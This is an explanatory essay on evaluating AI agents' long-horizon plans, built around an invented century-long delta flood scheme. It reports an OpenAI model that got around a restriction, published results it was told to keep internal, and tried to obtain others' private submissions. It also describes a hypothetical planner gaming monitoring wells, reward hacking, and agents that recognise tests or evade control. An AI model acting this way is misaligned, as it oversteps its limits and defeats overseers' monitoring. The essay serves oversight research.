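# Can the long-horizon plans of a highly capable AI be trusted, and how can they be evaluated?

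## What is a long-horizon plan, and what does trusting one involve?

A long-horizon plan is a plan whose main results arrive too late for the people who approve it to judge them and correct course. Governments already make such plans for sea defences, forests and nuclear waste. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as databases and code, may come to propose them too, and may become better at planning than the officials who must approve or reject their plans. Those officials must evaluate each plan decades before it succeeds or fails. The planner is the AI agent that proposes or carries out the plan, and the overseer is the person or body that must approve, watch or stop it.

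In an invented case, the delta scheme, the government of a low-lying river delta asks an AI agent how to keep the land habitable. The agent proposes a 100-year programme of storm-surge barriers, resettlement of the lowest-lying villages, and groundwater recharge, which channels river water back into the aquifers so that the land above them sinks more slowly. Each commissioner supervises the work for ten years. The first signs the plan and sees a few barriers built and a few thousand people moved before retiring, but it is the ninth or tenth who finds out whether the plan worked.

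Researchers use "horizon" in several ways. In the textbook section *Agent Design Space*, Poole and Mackworth use it for how far ahead an agent looks when deciding what to do. A myopic agent looks one step ahead, and a finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead. An indefinite-horizon planner looks as far ahead as it needs to reach the goal, and an infinite-horizon planner works as if it will go on forever, like the module that keeps a walking robot upright. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 papers on AI agents, instead uses the word for the length of a task, measured by the number of decisions or actions between start and finish.

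Neither count measures calendar time. A forester who plants oaks makes a handful of decisions and waits a century, while a coding agent can make a thousand decisions in an afternoon. The delta scheme is long-horizon because the wait between approval and result is long compared with a commissioner's term. A twelve-year irrigation project would be long-horizon for a commissioner who leaves after ten years, but not for a permanent agency that keeps good records and can still stop the work in year eleven.

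### Fixed plans and contingent plans

The simplest plan is a fixed one, a list of actions to carry out in order whatever happens. A contingent plan branches, giving an action for each foreseen turn of events. Meuleau and Smith (2012), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, showed how to find the best plan with at most k branch points. The plan is fixed when k is zero, and if k is unlimited it can be a complete policy, which is a rule for every situation that could arise.

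Their method treats looking as an action that the planner can use only a limited number of times. The planner follows a fixed sequence of actions until it looks, then picks the best continuation for what it observes. The value of looking is therefore the average value of the best continuation after each possible observation, weighted by the probability of that observation.

Some made-up numbers for the delta show the gain from choosing later. By year 30 the sea has risen either slowly or fast, with equal probability, and the incoming commissioner can either raise the barriers or move more people inland. After a slow rise, raising the barriers is worth 10 points and moving people is worth 4. After a fast rise, raising the barriers is worth nothing and moving people is worth 6. A plan that fixes either choice in advance averages 5 points. If the commissioner reads the tide gauge before choosing,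 the average is 8.

Meuleau and Smith, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, gave reasons to keep a Mars rover's daily plans simple rather than branch everywhere. Scientists and mission staff had to understand and change the plans, engineers had to simulate them in detail and in little time, and the rover had limited storage and bandwidth. The delta has no bandwidth problem, but its overseers still have to understand the plan and test it. If each new commissioner reviews the scheme on arrival, and each review can have three outcomes, the nine reviews after the start give 3^9, or 19,683, possible courses for the century, which is more than any commissioner will read. Even the full tree has no branch for an unforeseen contingency, because the mathematics starts from a finite list of situations and such an event has no place on it.

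### How small risks add up

A long plan also has many years in which to fail. Let f be the chance of failure in any one year, and suppose that f never changes and that one year's luck has no bearing on the next. The scheme survives one year with probability 1 − f and survives T years with probability (1 − f)^T. The chance that it fails at some point within T years is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^T

With f at 1% and T at 100, the chance of survival is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of failure is about 63%. Hydrologists reason the same way about rivers. In its guide *Floods*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) defines a 100-year flood as one with a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, and assumes that such floods are statistically independent.

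The danger is hard to see within a single term. If the yearly chance is one in 100, a commissioner who serves ten of those years has about a 90% chance of an uneventful term. Holding the risk over the whole century to 5% would require a yearly chance of about one in 2,000, and the commissioner could not tell from ten uneventful years which of the two rates was the true one.

The assumptions are crude. Barriers age and seas rise, so f would probably increase, though a commissioner who learns from a near miss might reduce it. For a river, analysts estimate f from the yearly peak flows at a gauge, as USGS describes in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. Nobody has such a record for century-long plans by AI agents, so any figure for the planner's own mistakes is a guess.

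### Relying on a plan and trusting its maker

A commissioner can rely on a plan without trusting whoever made it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier illustrated this distinction with Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they depended on his habits and not on his good will towards them. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will and accepting the risk that it runs out.

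In her lectures *Trust* (1991), she added that to trust people is to give them discretion over how best to look after something, and "to delay the accounting for a while". For the delta, that delay is longer than a working life.

Her point about discretion suggests a practical test of how much trust a plan demands, which is to look at how much it leaves the planner to decide later. If the delta scheme is a fixed list of works, engineers can check the list, and the commissioner need not care who wrote it or whether the author still exists. The same goes for a contingent plan with every branch written out. But if the proposal includes a line such as "from year 40 the planner will adjust recharge rates as conditions require", the commissioner is handing over discretion, and engineers cannot determine whether that is wise by checking the document. An honest and able planner may also deserve trust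 even when its plan should not be relied on, for example because the plan uses somebody else's bad sea-level data.

Trust is also limited in scope. Baier analyses it as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions, because nobody put the decoration in his care. A planner in charge of the groundwater would be untrustworthy in the same way if it began to reorganise the delta's fisheries.

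Political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that we trust others because they value continuing their relationship with us, and so have their own reasons to take our interests into account (quoted by InterPARES Trust, an archival research project). This account fits the delta poorly because the first commissioner's relationship with the planner lasts ten years. The planner may have such a reason to serve her interests in year 5, but it won't in year 60 unless it also values its relationship with her successors.

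The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* objects to Hardin's account with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes having them around to daydream about. His interest in keeping them makes him reliable, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why he treated them well. Critics of Baier's account point out that people trust strangers without presuming any good will.

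The commissioner does not need to settle the even harder question of whether an AI agent can have good will. She can ask instead how likely it is that the planner's motive, whatever it is, will exist and endure, which some philosophers, including Hardin and Diego Gambetta, take to be the central problem of trustworthiness. *The practice of trust* quotes Gambetta's version, in which trusting someone means thinking it likely enough that he will act to our benefit, or at least not to our harm, that we would consider cooperating with him. On this thinner view, the planner's motives still matter as evidence of how it will act, because a planner that serves the delta only while somebody is watching will act differently once nobody is.

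### The three claims within trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives competence and willingness as clear conditions of trustworthiness. For a plan that lasts a century, it is worth distinguishing willingness now from willingness later. A commissioner who trusts the planner with the delta is therefore claiming that the planner is competent, that its aims are the ones it has stated, and that it will keep to them for as long as the plan runs. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

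A planner can be honest with the commissioner about its goals and still lack the competence to achieve them. Its goal may be to keep the delta habitable, and that goal may never change, but if it misjudges how fast the clay under the barriers settles, the barriers could fail.

A failure of aims is harder to spot, and understanding how one could arise requires knowing how developers train such systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which the goal is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of γ^t r_t over all steps t. Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

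The trained aim can differ from the stated aim in both the reward and the discount in that formula. The reward may be for the wrong thing. If trainers rewarded proposals that officials approved, the planner may have learned to win approval, and it would then favour barriers, which a commissioner can show to visitors, over recharge, which happens underground. Qi and colleagues warn that standard training methods are prone to reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well in training but that the designers would reject if they understood it. The discount may also be too steep. With one step per year and γ at 0.97, a benefit in year 100 counts for about 5% of the same benefit today, so a planner with that policy could neglect the last decades of the scheme without any ill will towards the people who will live in them.

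Constancy fails when a planner with the right aims in year 1 no longer has them in year 40. Its developers may retrain it, or its aims may shift as it learns from its own work. It is also unclear what counts as the planner. Chen and colleagues distinguish the agent, meaning the model that chooses each action, from the harness, the surrounding software that stores its memory, runs its tools and restarts it after errors. Over a century the government would surely replace both, probably many times. A planner's promise to keep its aims cannot bind a cheaper model that a budget office installs in year 25, so constancy depends partly on the people who maintain the system.

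All three claims have to hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all three hold is only about 73%. Constancy is also subject to the compounding rule, because each year adds another chance of drift.

### What an overseer can look at

The commissioner has several kinds of evidence. She can look at what the scheme has achieved so far and how the planner has done on shorter tasks. She can have engineers examine the plan's barrier heights and pumping rates, and the assumptions behind them. If the planner is a language model, she can read its reasoning trace, the text in which the model works through a task before and between its actions. She can ask its developers how they trained it and what they rewarded. She also has the planner's promises, including any promise that it has planned for what might go wrong.

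These do not bear equally on the three claims. A barrier that holds in a storm is good evidence of the planner's competence but poor evidence of its aims, because a planner that cared only about approval would also build a sound barrier. Training records bear more directly on aims. Evaluators can check the plan's content whatever the planner's aims are, which is the main advantage of this method, but the check covers only what the plan spells out. Chen and colleagues report that, in the literature they cover, a single pass-or-fail verdict at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers have responded by scoring the steps along the way. Qi and colleagues also want evaluators to record process signals, such as how often an agent breaks a constraint, alongside final outcomes.

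Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that agents capable of long-term planning have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing is unlikely to uncover this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. They conclude that developers should not be permitted to build such agents. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre where Cohen was a fellow, asks in its notice *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) how a tester can learn whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the chance to do so. The paper's argument is based on incentives and concerns systems more capable than any that existed when they wrote it. If the argument is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of a very capable planner's aims, though an engineer could still check parts of its plan directly, such as the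 height of a barrier.

Researchers have measured existing AI agents on tasks that take hours, not decades. The best-known measure, the 50% time horizon from the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Chen and colleagues write that on tasks spanning hours, agents still lose track of earlier decisions, declare half-finished jobs done and drift from the goal. Comparing these tasks with the roughly 876,000 hours in a century is not quite fair, because METR counts human labour and a team of experts might draft the delta scheme in a few months. An AI agent may well be able to draft one before long. But nobody has watched an AI agent run anything like the delta for even one commissioner's term, so any belief that it could do so for ten terms is an inference from much shorter runs.

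## Can early results or a record on short tasks vouch for a long plan?

By the end of her ten years, the first delta commissioner will have a decade of measurements from the scheme. She may also know how the planner has done on thousands of tasks that each took hours. Neither record covers the plan's other ninety years, so she needs a reason to treat either one as evidence of how those years will go.

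### Predicting late results from early ones

Medical researchers have the same difficulty over shorter periods. A cancer trial may need years to show whether patients live longer, so doctors often use tumour size as a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, showed how to combine several surrogates into one estimate of a late effect and what must be true for the estimate to be right.

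Their method needs two groups of people. In the experimental group, researchers know who received the treatment, W, and have the early measurements, S, but the late outcome, Y, has not happened yet. In the observational group, they have both S and Y and need not know who received the treatment. They also have some background facts, X, about everyone. From the observational group they estimate the surrogate index, which is the average late outcome among people with given early measurements and a given background:

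μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then work out the index for each person in the experimental group and compare the treated with the untreated. In the simplest case, with a randomised experiment, one surrogate and a straight-line relationship, the estimated effect is

τ = γ × (S₁ − S₀)

Here S₁ and S₀ are the average early measurements with and without the treatment, and γ is how much higher the late outcome tends to be for each extra unit of the early measurement. Suppose that in older deltas, each centimetre of sinking avoided in the first decade was associated with 3 percentage points more land still habitable after a century. If the scheme avoids 4 centimetres of sinking in its first decade, the estimated gain is 12 percentage points.

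The estimate depends on three assumptions. First, treatment must be as good as random among people with the same background. Second, the early measurements must carry the whole effect, so that once researchers know S and X, learning whether someone received the treatment would not change their forecast of Y. Athey and colleagues call this surrogacy. Third, the same early measurements must go with the same late outcomes in both groups, which they call comparability. They prove that researchers cannot test these assumptions with the two incomplete data sets the method uses.

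The researchers tested the index on a job programme for welfare recipients in 1980s California, using nine years of data. They treated Riverside as the experimental site, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 outside it, and hid its long-term results. The observational group was 13,725 people at three other sites. The Riverside programme raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The index estimated an increase of 6.1 points using only the first six quarters of data.

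Taking the effect over those six quarters as the long-run effect would have been much less accurate. That effect was 11.7 points, but the programme's benefit later faded. Companies that run online experiments sometimes use this shortcut, perhaps multiplying the short-run effect on a metric by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls it an "autosurrogate". The index did better because it used data from the other sites on how early jobs and earnings related to later employment. It still needed more than one quarter of data, since a single quarter gave an estimate of only 1.1 points.

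Because Athey and colleagues had the hidden results, they could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of surrogates, they found no sign that the programme had affected employment except through those surrogates. The comparability assumption failed their statistical test, but the estimate was still close to the truth. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data would reveal almost nothing about the effect, which could be anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

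Other tests of the method have also relied on outcomes that were already known. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. In *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang checked the method against nine long-term randomised trials. Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies. That is practical for job training, where a result takes nine years. The delta commissioner would need records of completed century-long schemes in places where the sea rose about as fast as it will in hers.

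### When the planner knows which measures count

Even a good library would help little if the planner could optimize for the measurements. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertisements. If people who click on informative advertisements tend to buy the product, clicks look like a good surrogate for sales. But a clickbait advertisement attracts many clicks from people who have no interest in buying. Teachers who coach pupils for one test create the same problem.

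Suppose the commission measures sinking in the delta at 20 wells, and the planner knows where they are. It pumps most of the recharge water into the ground beside them. The wells record 4 centimetres of sinking avoided, but the average across the delta is only half a centimetre. The index gives a gain of 12 points, when the same rule applied to the whole delta would give 1.5. Nobody has falsified a reading, and the records from the older deltas may be sound. The index overstates the gain because the engineers in those deltas did not choose where to pump based on where the wells were.

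A planner that learned in training to win approval may prefer sites where the readings improve, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. This is reward hacking that nobody discovers for several decades.

Athey and colleagues also worked out how large the index's error can be. Suppose comparability holds and, among places with identical early measurements, having the scheme changes the late outcome by at most c. Then the error in the estimated effect is at most c. If nobody can put a limit on that change and the outcome has no natural limits, the early data cannot rule out any effect, however large or harmful. For the commissioner, c is the most damage the plan could do without changing any of her gauge readings. She would have to get that figure from hydrologists, and if the planner is better at hydrology than they are, they may not think of the worst case.

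Surrogates can mislead even when no one games them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) deals with hidden causes that affect both the early and the late outcome. For example, a rich district might maintain its pumps well, which improves the early readings, and also repair its barriers in year 70. An analyst who does not know about the district's wealth will credit the early readings with the later success. In the worst case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the early measure and worsens the late outcome.

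The commissioner can make gaming harder by using more measures, which Athey and colleagues expect to reduce the bias, and by sending surveyors to randomly chosen places after the pumps are running. These precautions work best for a fixed plan, because a planner that has already handed over its list of works cannot change the list to suit measurements chosen later. A planner with discretion over pumping can adjust it every year as it learns where the surveyors go.

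### How METR measures a time horizon

The planner's record on shorter tasks avoids some of these problems, because evaluators can see how each task ended. The usual summary of such a record is the 50% time horizon, which Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and attached to each one the time that a skilled person needs for it. They ran each AI agent on the tasks and fitted a curve to its success rate:

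S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a success rate of one half.

In early 2025 the best model on METR's list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. By May 2026, METR's page "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours. METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, which had become too easy to give more than a lower bound for this model.

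A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, which is too often for a project like building a sea barrier. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter, and they had too little data to measure horizons confidently at 95%. High reliability is hard to establish partly because it takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, evaluators need about 300 similar runs without a failure, which is feasible for tasks that take an hour.

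The tasks are also less messy than the delta scheme. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, lists several differences that Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. A computer could score every task automatically, the agents did not have to deal with other agents, and resource limits were loose. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs, they noticed that agents struggled most where clear feedback was missing or where they had to seek out relevant information. Nearly every part of a scheme whose results take decades lacks clear feedback.

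### From even odds to reliability

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to a more demanding one. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, provided that it has not failed already. That chance is the hazard rate. If it is constant, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and its success rate is

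S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability p, one solves for t:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

If an AI has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, it has a 99% chance on a task of about 14 minutes (16 × log₂(1/0.99) hours) and a 99.9% chance on one of about 83 seconds. Its chance of success falls to 25% on a 32-hour task and to one in 1,024 on a 160-hour task, which is about a month of full-time work.

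The same formula shows how much a planner would have to improve. If drafting the delta scheme takes a person-year of expert work, say 2,000 hours, a planner that drafts it correctly 99% of the time needs a 50% horizon of about 138,000 hours, or 69 person-years. That is about 13 doublings from 16 hours. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, a planner would get there in under eight years, and sooner if they doubled faster. The calculation covers only the drafting, not the decisions a planner would have to make in the delta over a century.

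If the hazard rate is constant, as in Ord's model, an agent that has worked for ten hours without failing is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first. Past success is still evidence that the agent has a low hazard rate. But once evaluators know the rate, early success in a run gives them no further reason to expect the rest to go well.

### Does the risk change during a task?

Ord fitted his curve to METR's data for six agents and found that it matched about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He thought a constant hazard made sense if long tasks are chains of smaller ones and an agent that fails at any of them rarely recovers. The people in METR's data did not follow this pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they managed more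 than 20%. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes, though Ord pointed out that mixing people of different ability could produce the same curve.

He changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve. With h still standing for the 50% horizon, it reads

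S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The table applies both versions to a 16-hour horizon.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 99% success | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
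| Longest task at 80% success | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Success on a 32-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |

A falling hazard improves the odds of completing very long tasks but makes high reliability harder to achieve, because more of the failures come early. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer than the Weibull does. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

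It is also disputed whether the hazard really falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a curve of this kind can't settle the question, because it mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 100 hours and the other half have a half-life of one hour, and the hazard in each is constant. The overall success rate is 47% for ten-hour tasks and 44% for 20-hour tasks. The rate falls so little after ten hours because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by then and only the easy ones are left, but this makes it look as if agents become safer.

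Repeated runs offer a way round this. If the hazard is constant, doing a task twice carries the same total risk as doing one task of twice the length. Evaluators can therefore measure how often two runs of a task both succeed, then find how long a task must be for a single run to succeed equally often. The hazard is constant if that task is twice as long as the original, and rises later in the task if it is less than twice as long.

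Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found a falling hazard for none of the models. In the older of METR's two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard for the five most capable models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The evidence from the newer release was weaker. Only five of its leading models had enough suitable runs for the most careful version of the test, and three of those showed a rising hazard. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a rising hazard.

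This is a single-author preprint, and the result depends on assumptions that Zhao says cannot be verified from the data. It assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. The hazard might also appear to rise only because tasks get harder for AI agents faster than they get longer for people. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths to test this.

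This dispute affects what the commissioner can conclude from thirty good years. If some delta schemes are easy and others hard, those years make it more likely that hers is easy, and she has some reason to relax. If risk builds up within a scheme because each early mistake makes the next more likely, the worst might come just after those thirty years. The METR data do not settle which is true even for a day of software work.

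### Drift and incoherence

A failure rate also doesn't show how an agent fails. Chen and colleagues describe coherence as acting at every step on one consistent picture of the goal and the plan, even as that picture develops. An agent can lose coherence by forgetting earlier commitments or contradicting itself. It can also drift, working steadily towards something that is no longer quite the goal it was given.

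The errors from these two failures add up differently over a long plan. Suppose the planner sets the recharge rate once a year, and each decision leaves the land 1 millimetre too high or too low. If the errors are random and independent, most of them cancel, and after 100 years the typical total is about 10 millimetres. If the planner has drifted and every error goes the same way, the total is 100 millimetres. An incoherent planner is therefore less dangerous than one that has drifted when mistakes can offset each other, as in pumping, but not when a single contradictory decision can cause serious harm, such as opening a floodgate during a storm.

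Evaluators can tell incoherence from shared drift by running the same task many times, because incoherence scatters the results while shared drift moves them all in the same direction. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that an agent hasn't drifted.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A model trained specifically to remember its instructions followed them for longer, so forgetting was at least part of the reason long runs went off course, and developers could reduce it. OpenAI did not publish the size of the improvement, and the runs it tested lasted weeks at most.

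### What OpenAI's tests missed

According to the same account, dated 20 July 2026, OpenAI let some staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods. The company had tested the model beforehand, but the staff soon saw it behave in ways the tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew access while it worked on the problem.

In one case, staff had told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the task's instructions said to publish them. The model got around a restriction and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up at the same restriction. The new model was more persistent, which also made it useful for difficult problems.

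In another case, the model took a series of steps to try to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. OpenAI says each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the outcome they led to. Its safeguards had mostly judged one action at a time, so OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run and can pause it.

A government could make the same mistake slowly. Suppose the planner proposes cutting the maintenance budget for the barriers by 7% at each of the nine reviews after the start. It gives a sensible reason each time, and each commissioner approves the cut put to her. By the end of the century the budget is 52% of what it was, though no commissioner agreed to cut it by nearly half. Only someone who compared each proposal with the original budget, instead of the previous budget, would notice.

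OpenAI's evidence is limited because the company was reporting on its own model and described a handful of incidents without saying how many runs went well. The incidents still show that a model can pass a developer's tests and then misbehave on longer work, though not that it hid anything during the tests. The model had told its user that it was getting around a safeguard.

### Can a test clear a long-term planner?

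Writing in *Science* in April 2024, Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about concealment by agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. If developers give such an agent the goal of maximising its reward but keep the power to withhold that reward, the agent can secure more reward by taking that power from them. Bengio and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have a similar incentive, whether or not their developers used reinforcement learning.

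A safe test gives an agent no real opportunity to escape, so it cannot show whether the agent would take one. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) adds that an agent might recognise a test and behave well until the test ends, or behave well until a date by which it expects to be in use.

Suppose the commissioner starts with a 10% suspicion that the planner has bad aims, and that a planner with good aims always passes the test. If a planner with bad aims passes only one time in ten, a pass reduces her suspicion to about 1%. If a planner with bad aims can always recognise the test, it always passes, and her suspicion stays at 10%. Running 20 more tests of the same kind would not help, because it would pass those as well.

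The argument is strongest for a planner that cares about the distant future. A government cannot easily avoid the danger by asking for one that heavily discounts later rewards. Such a planner has less to gain from seizing control, but it also has little reason to protect the delta in year 90.

It is less clear that the incentive applies to agents built from language models. The argument assumes an agent that maximises something over the long term, and a model trained largely to imitate human text may not do that consistently. OpenAI's incidents partly support the argument, since a more persistent model did push harder against its restrictions. But it did so to finish its immediate task, and there is no sign that it was trying to escape its overseers. OpenAI was also able to turn the incidents into new tests, and it reports that improving the model's results on them made it safer in use. This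 remedy works when the old tests were too short or too narrow, but it would fail against an agent that could tell when it was being tested.

Bengio and colleagues would ban building such agents, not just using them, because they expect tests to miss the danger. Regulators would treat a system as "dangerously capable" if its developers had used enough resources to give it the dangerous abilities, even without proof of danger. The proposal also includes mandatory reporting and production controls.

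The proposal is weakest on where to draw the line. Osogami notes that its only specific criterion is the amount of computation used in training. Many recent agents get much of their ability from the computation they use while working on a problem, which a limit on training would miss. A planner could fall below the legal threshold and still plan better than every engineer in the delta if its owners let it run for long enough.

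Osogami would limit how long an agent may act without a human. In the simplest version, an agent may take T steps in a row only when people already know that runs of T − 1 steps carry very little risk. The rule suits work where a thousand steps take an afternoon. In the delta, the agent has to wait for the sea between steps, and nobody can learn that 50-year runs are safe in less than 50 years. The rule also wouldn't stop an agent that behaves well until a chosen date, a danger Osogami mentions.

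### The case for limited, monitored use

OpenAI argues that because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, developers should first release a model to a few people, watch it closely, and keep the ability to pause it or go back to an earlier version. This approach is meant to limit the harm a planner can do while people find out how it behaves, whether or not its aims are good.

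OpenAI gives some evidence that the new safeguards worked. It replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It also said it had seen no serious attempt to get past the safeguards in the several weeks between restoring access and publishing its account. But several weeks is a short time, and the kind of planner that Bengio and colleagues fear would also behave well under a monitor it could not yet defeat.

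Even in this case, OpenAI could not undo everything. It quickly took down the results that the model had published, but other people working on the same public problem had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The harm was slight because the method was only a better way to train a small language model.

The delta commissioner can apply OpenAI's approach to some parts of the scheme. She could let the planner control the recharge pumps in one district for a year, with engineers watching the water table and ready to restore the old rates. If that goes well, she could add a second district. She cannot do the same with resettlement, because once a village has moved inland and the sea has covered its fields, pausing the plan would not let the villagers return.

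## How far ahead can people or machines foresee?

Resettling a village is worthwhile only if the sea would otherwise have reached it, so the commissioner needs a forecast covering decades when she will no longer be in office before ordering it. The planner will supply one, but how much she should trust it depends on the planner's skill and on how far ahead anyone can forecast such things. Direct evidence is scarce because a forecast for 25 years from now can't be scored until then.

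### Forecasts scored after 25 years

The best evidence about people comes from political forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected as a side project in 1988 and 1997. Most looked up to 25 years ahead, and a few went further. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

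The forecasters considered 21 candidates in each year, nearly all of them countries. They estimated the chance that each would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would break away. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, since nobody expects them to predict who will be the American president in 25 years.

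Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group specialized in nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. Nine of the 1997 group specialized in borders and secession. On each subject, everyone else counted as a generalist, though most were highly educated.

Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, the score is

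(f − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table below includes a simple base-rate rule, which gives every candidate the same probability, equal to the share of candidates for which the event did happen. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the rule is hard to beat.

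| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The proliferation specialists did best. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a nuclear weapon and 9% to the rest, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested its first in 2006.

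Specialists in borders had no advantage over generalists, and both groups' errors grew about two and a half times as fast when they forecast border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of border changes may be less developed. Building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, but nobody has equally firm principles for predicting when a region will secede.

The delta scheme depends on both kinds of forecast. How fast clay settles under a barrier is an engineering question. Whether the upstream province will still release enough river water for the recharge in year 25 is more like a question about borders, and the commissioner has less reason to believe an expert's answer to it.

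Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers had also picked questions that gave forecasters a chance, and the period those questions covered turned out to be placid.

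Long-range forecasts are also hard to judge because history runs only once. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but a single nuclear attack before 2007 would have reversed the ranking. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the world was safe in those years or lucky. For the century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same estimate, 40% and 42%.

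Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the growth in error to extrapolate to longer horizons. On that curve, forecasts about borders become no better than a coin toss just after 50 years, while the proliferation specialists' forecasts are still better than a coin toss after 100. The curve is based on scores at only three horizons, and a coin toss is a weak baseline for rare events. Always predicting that no border would change is also better than a coin toss, with a score of 0.23 over 25 years.

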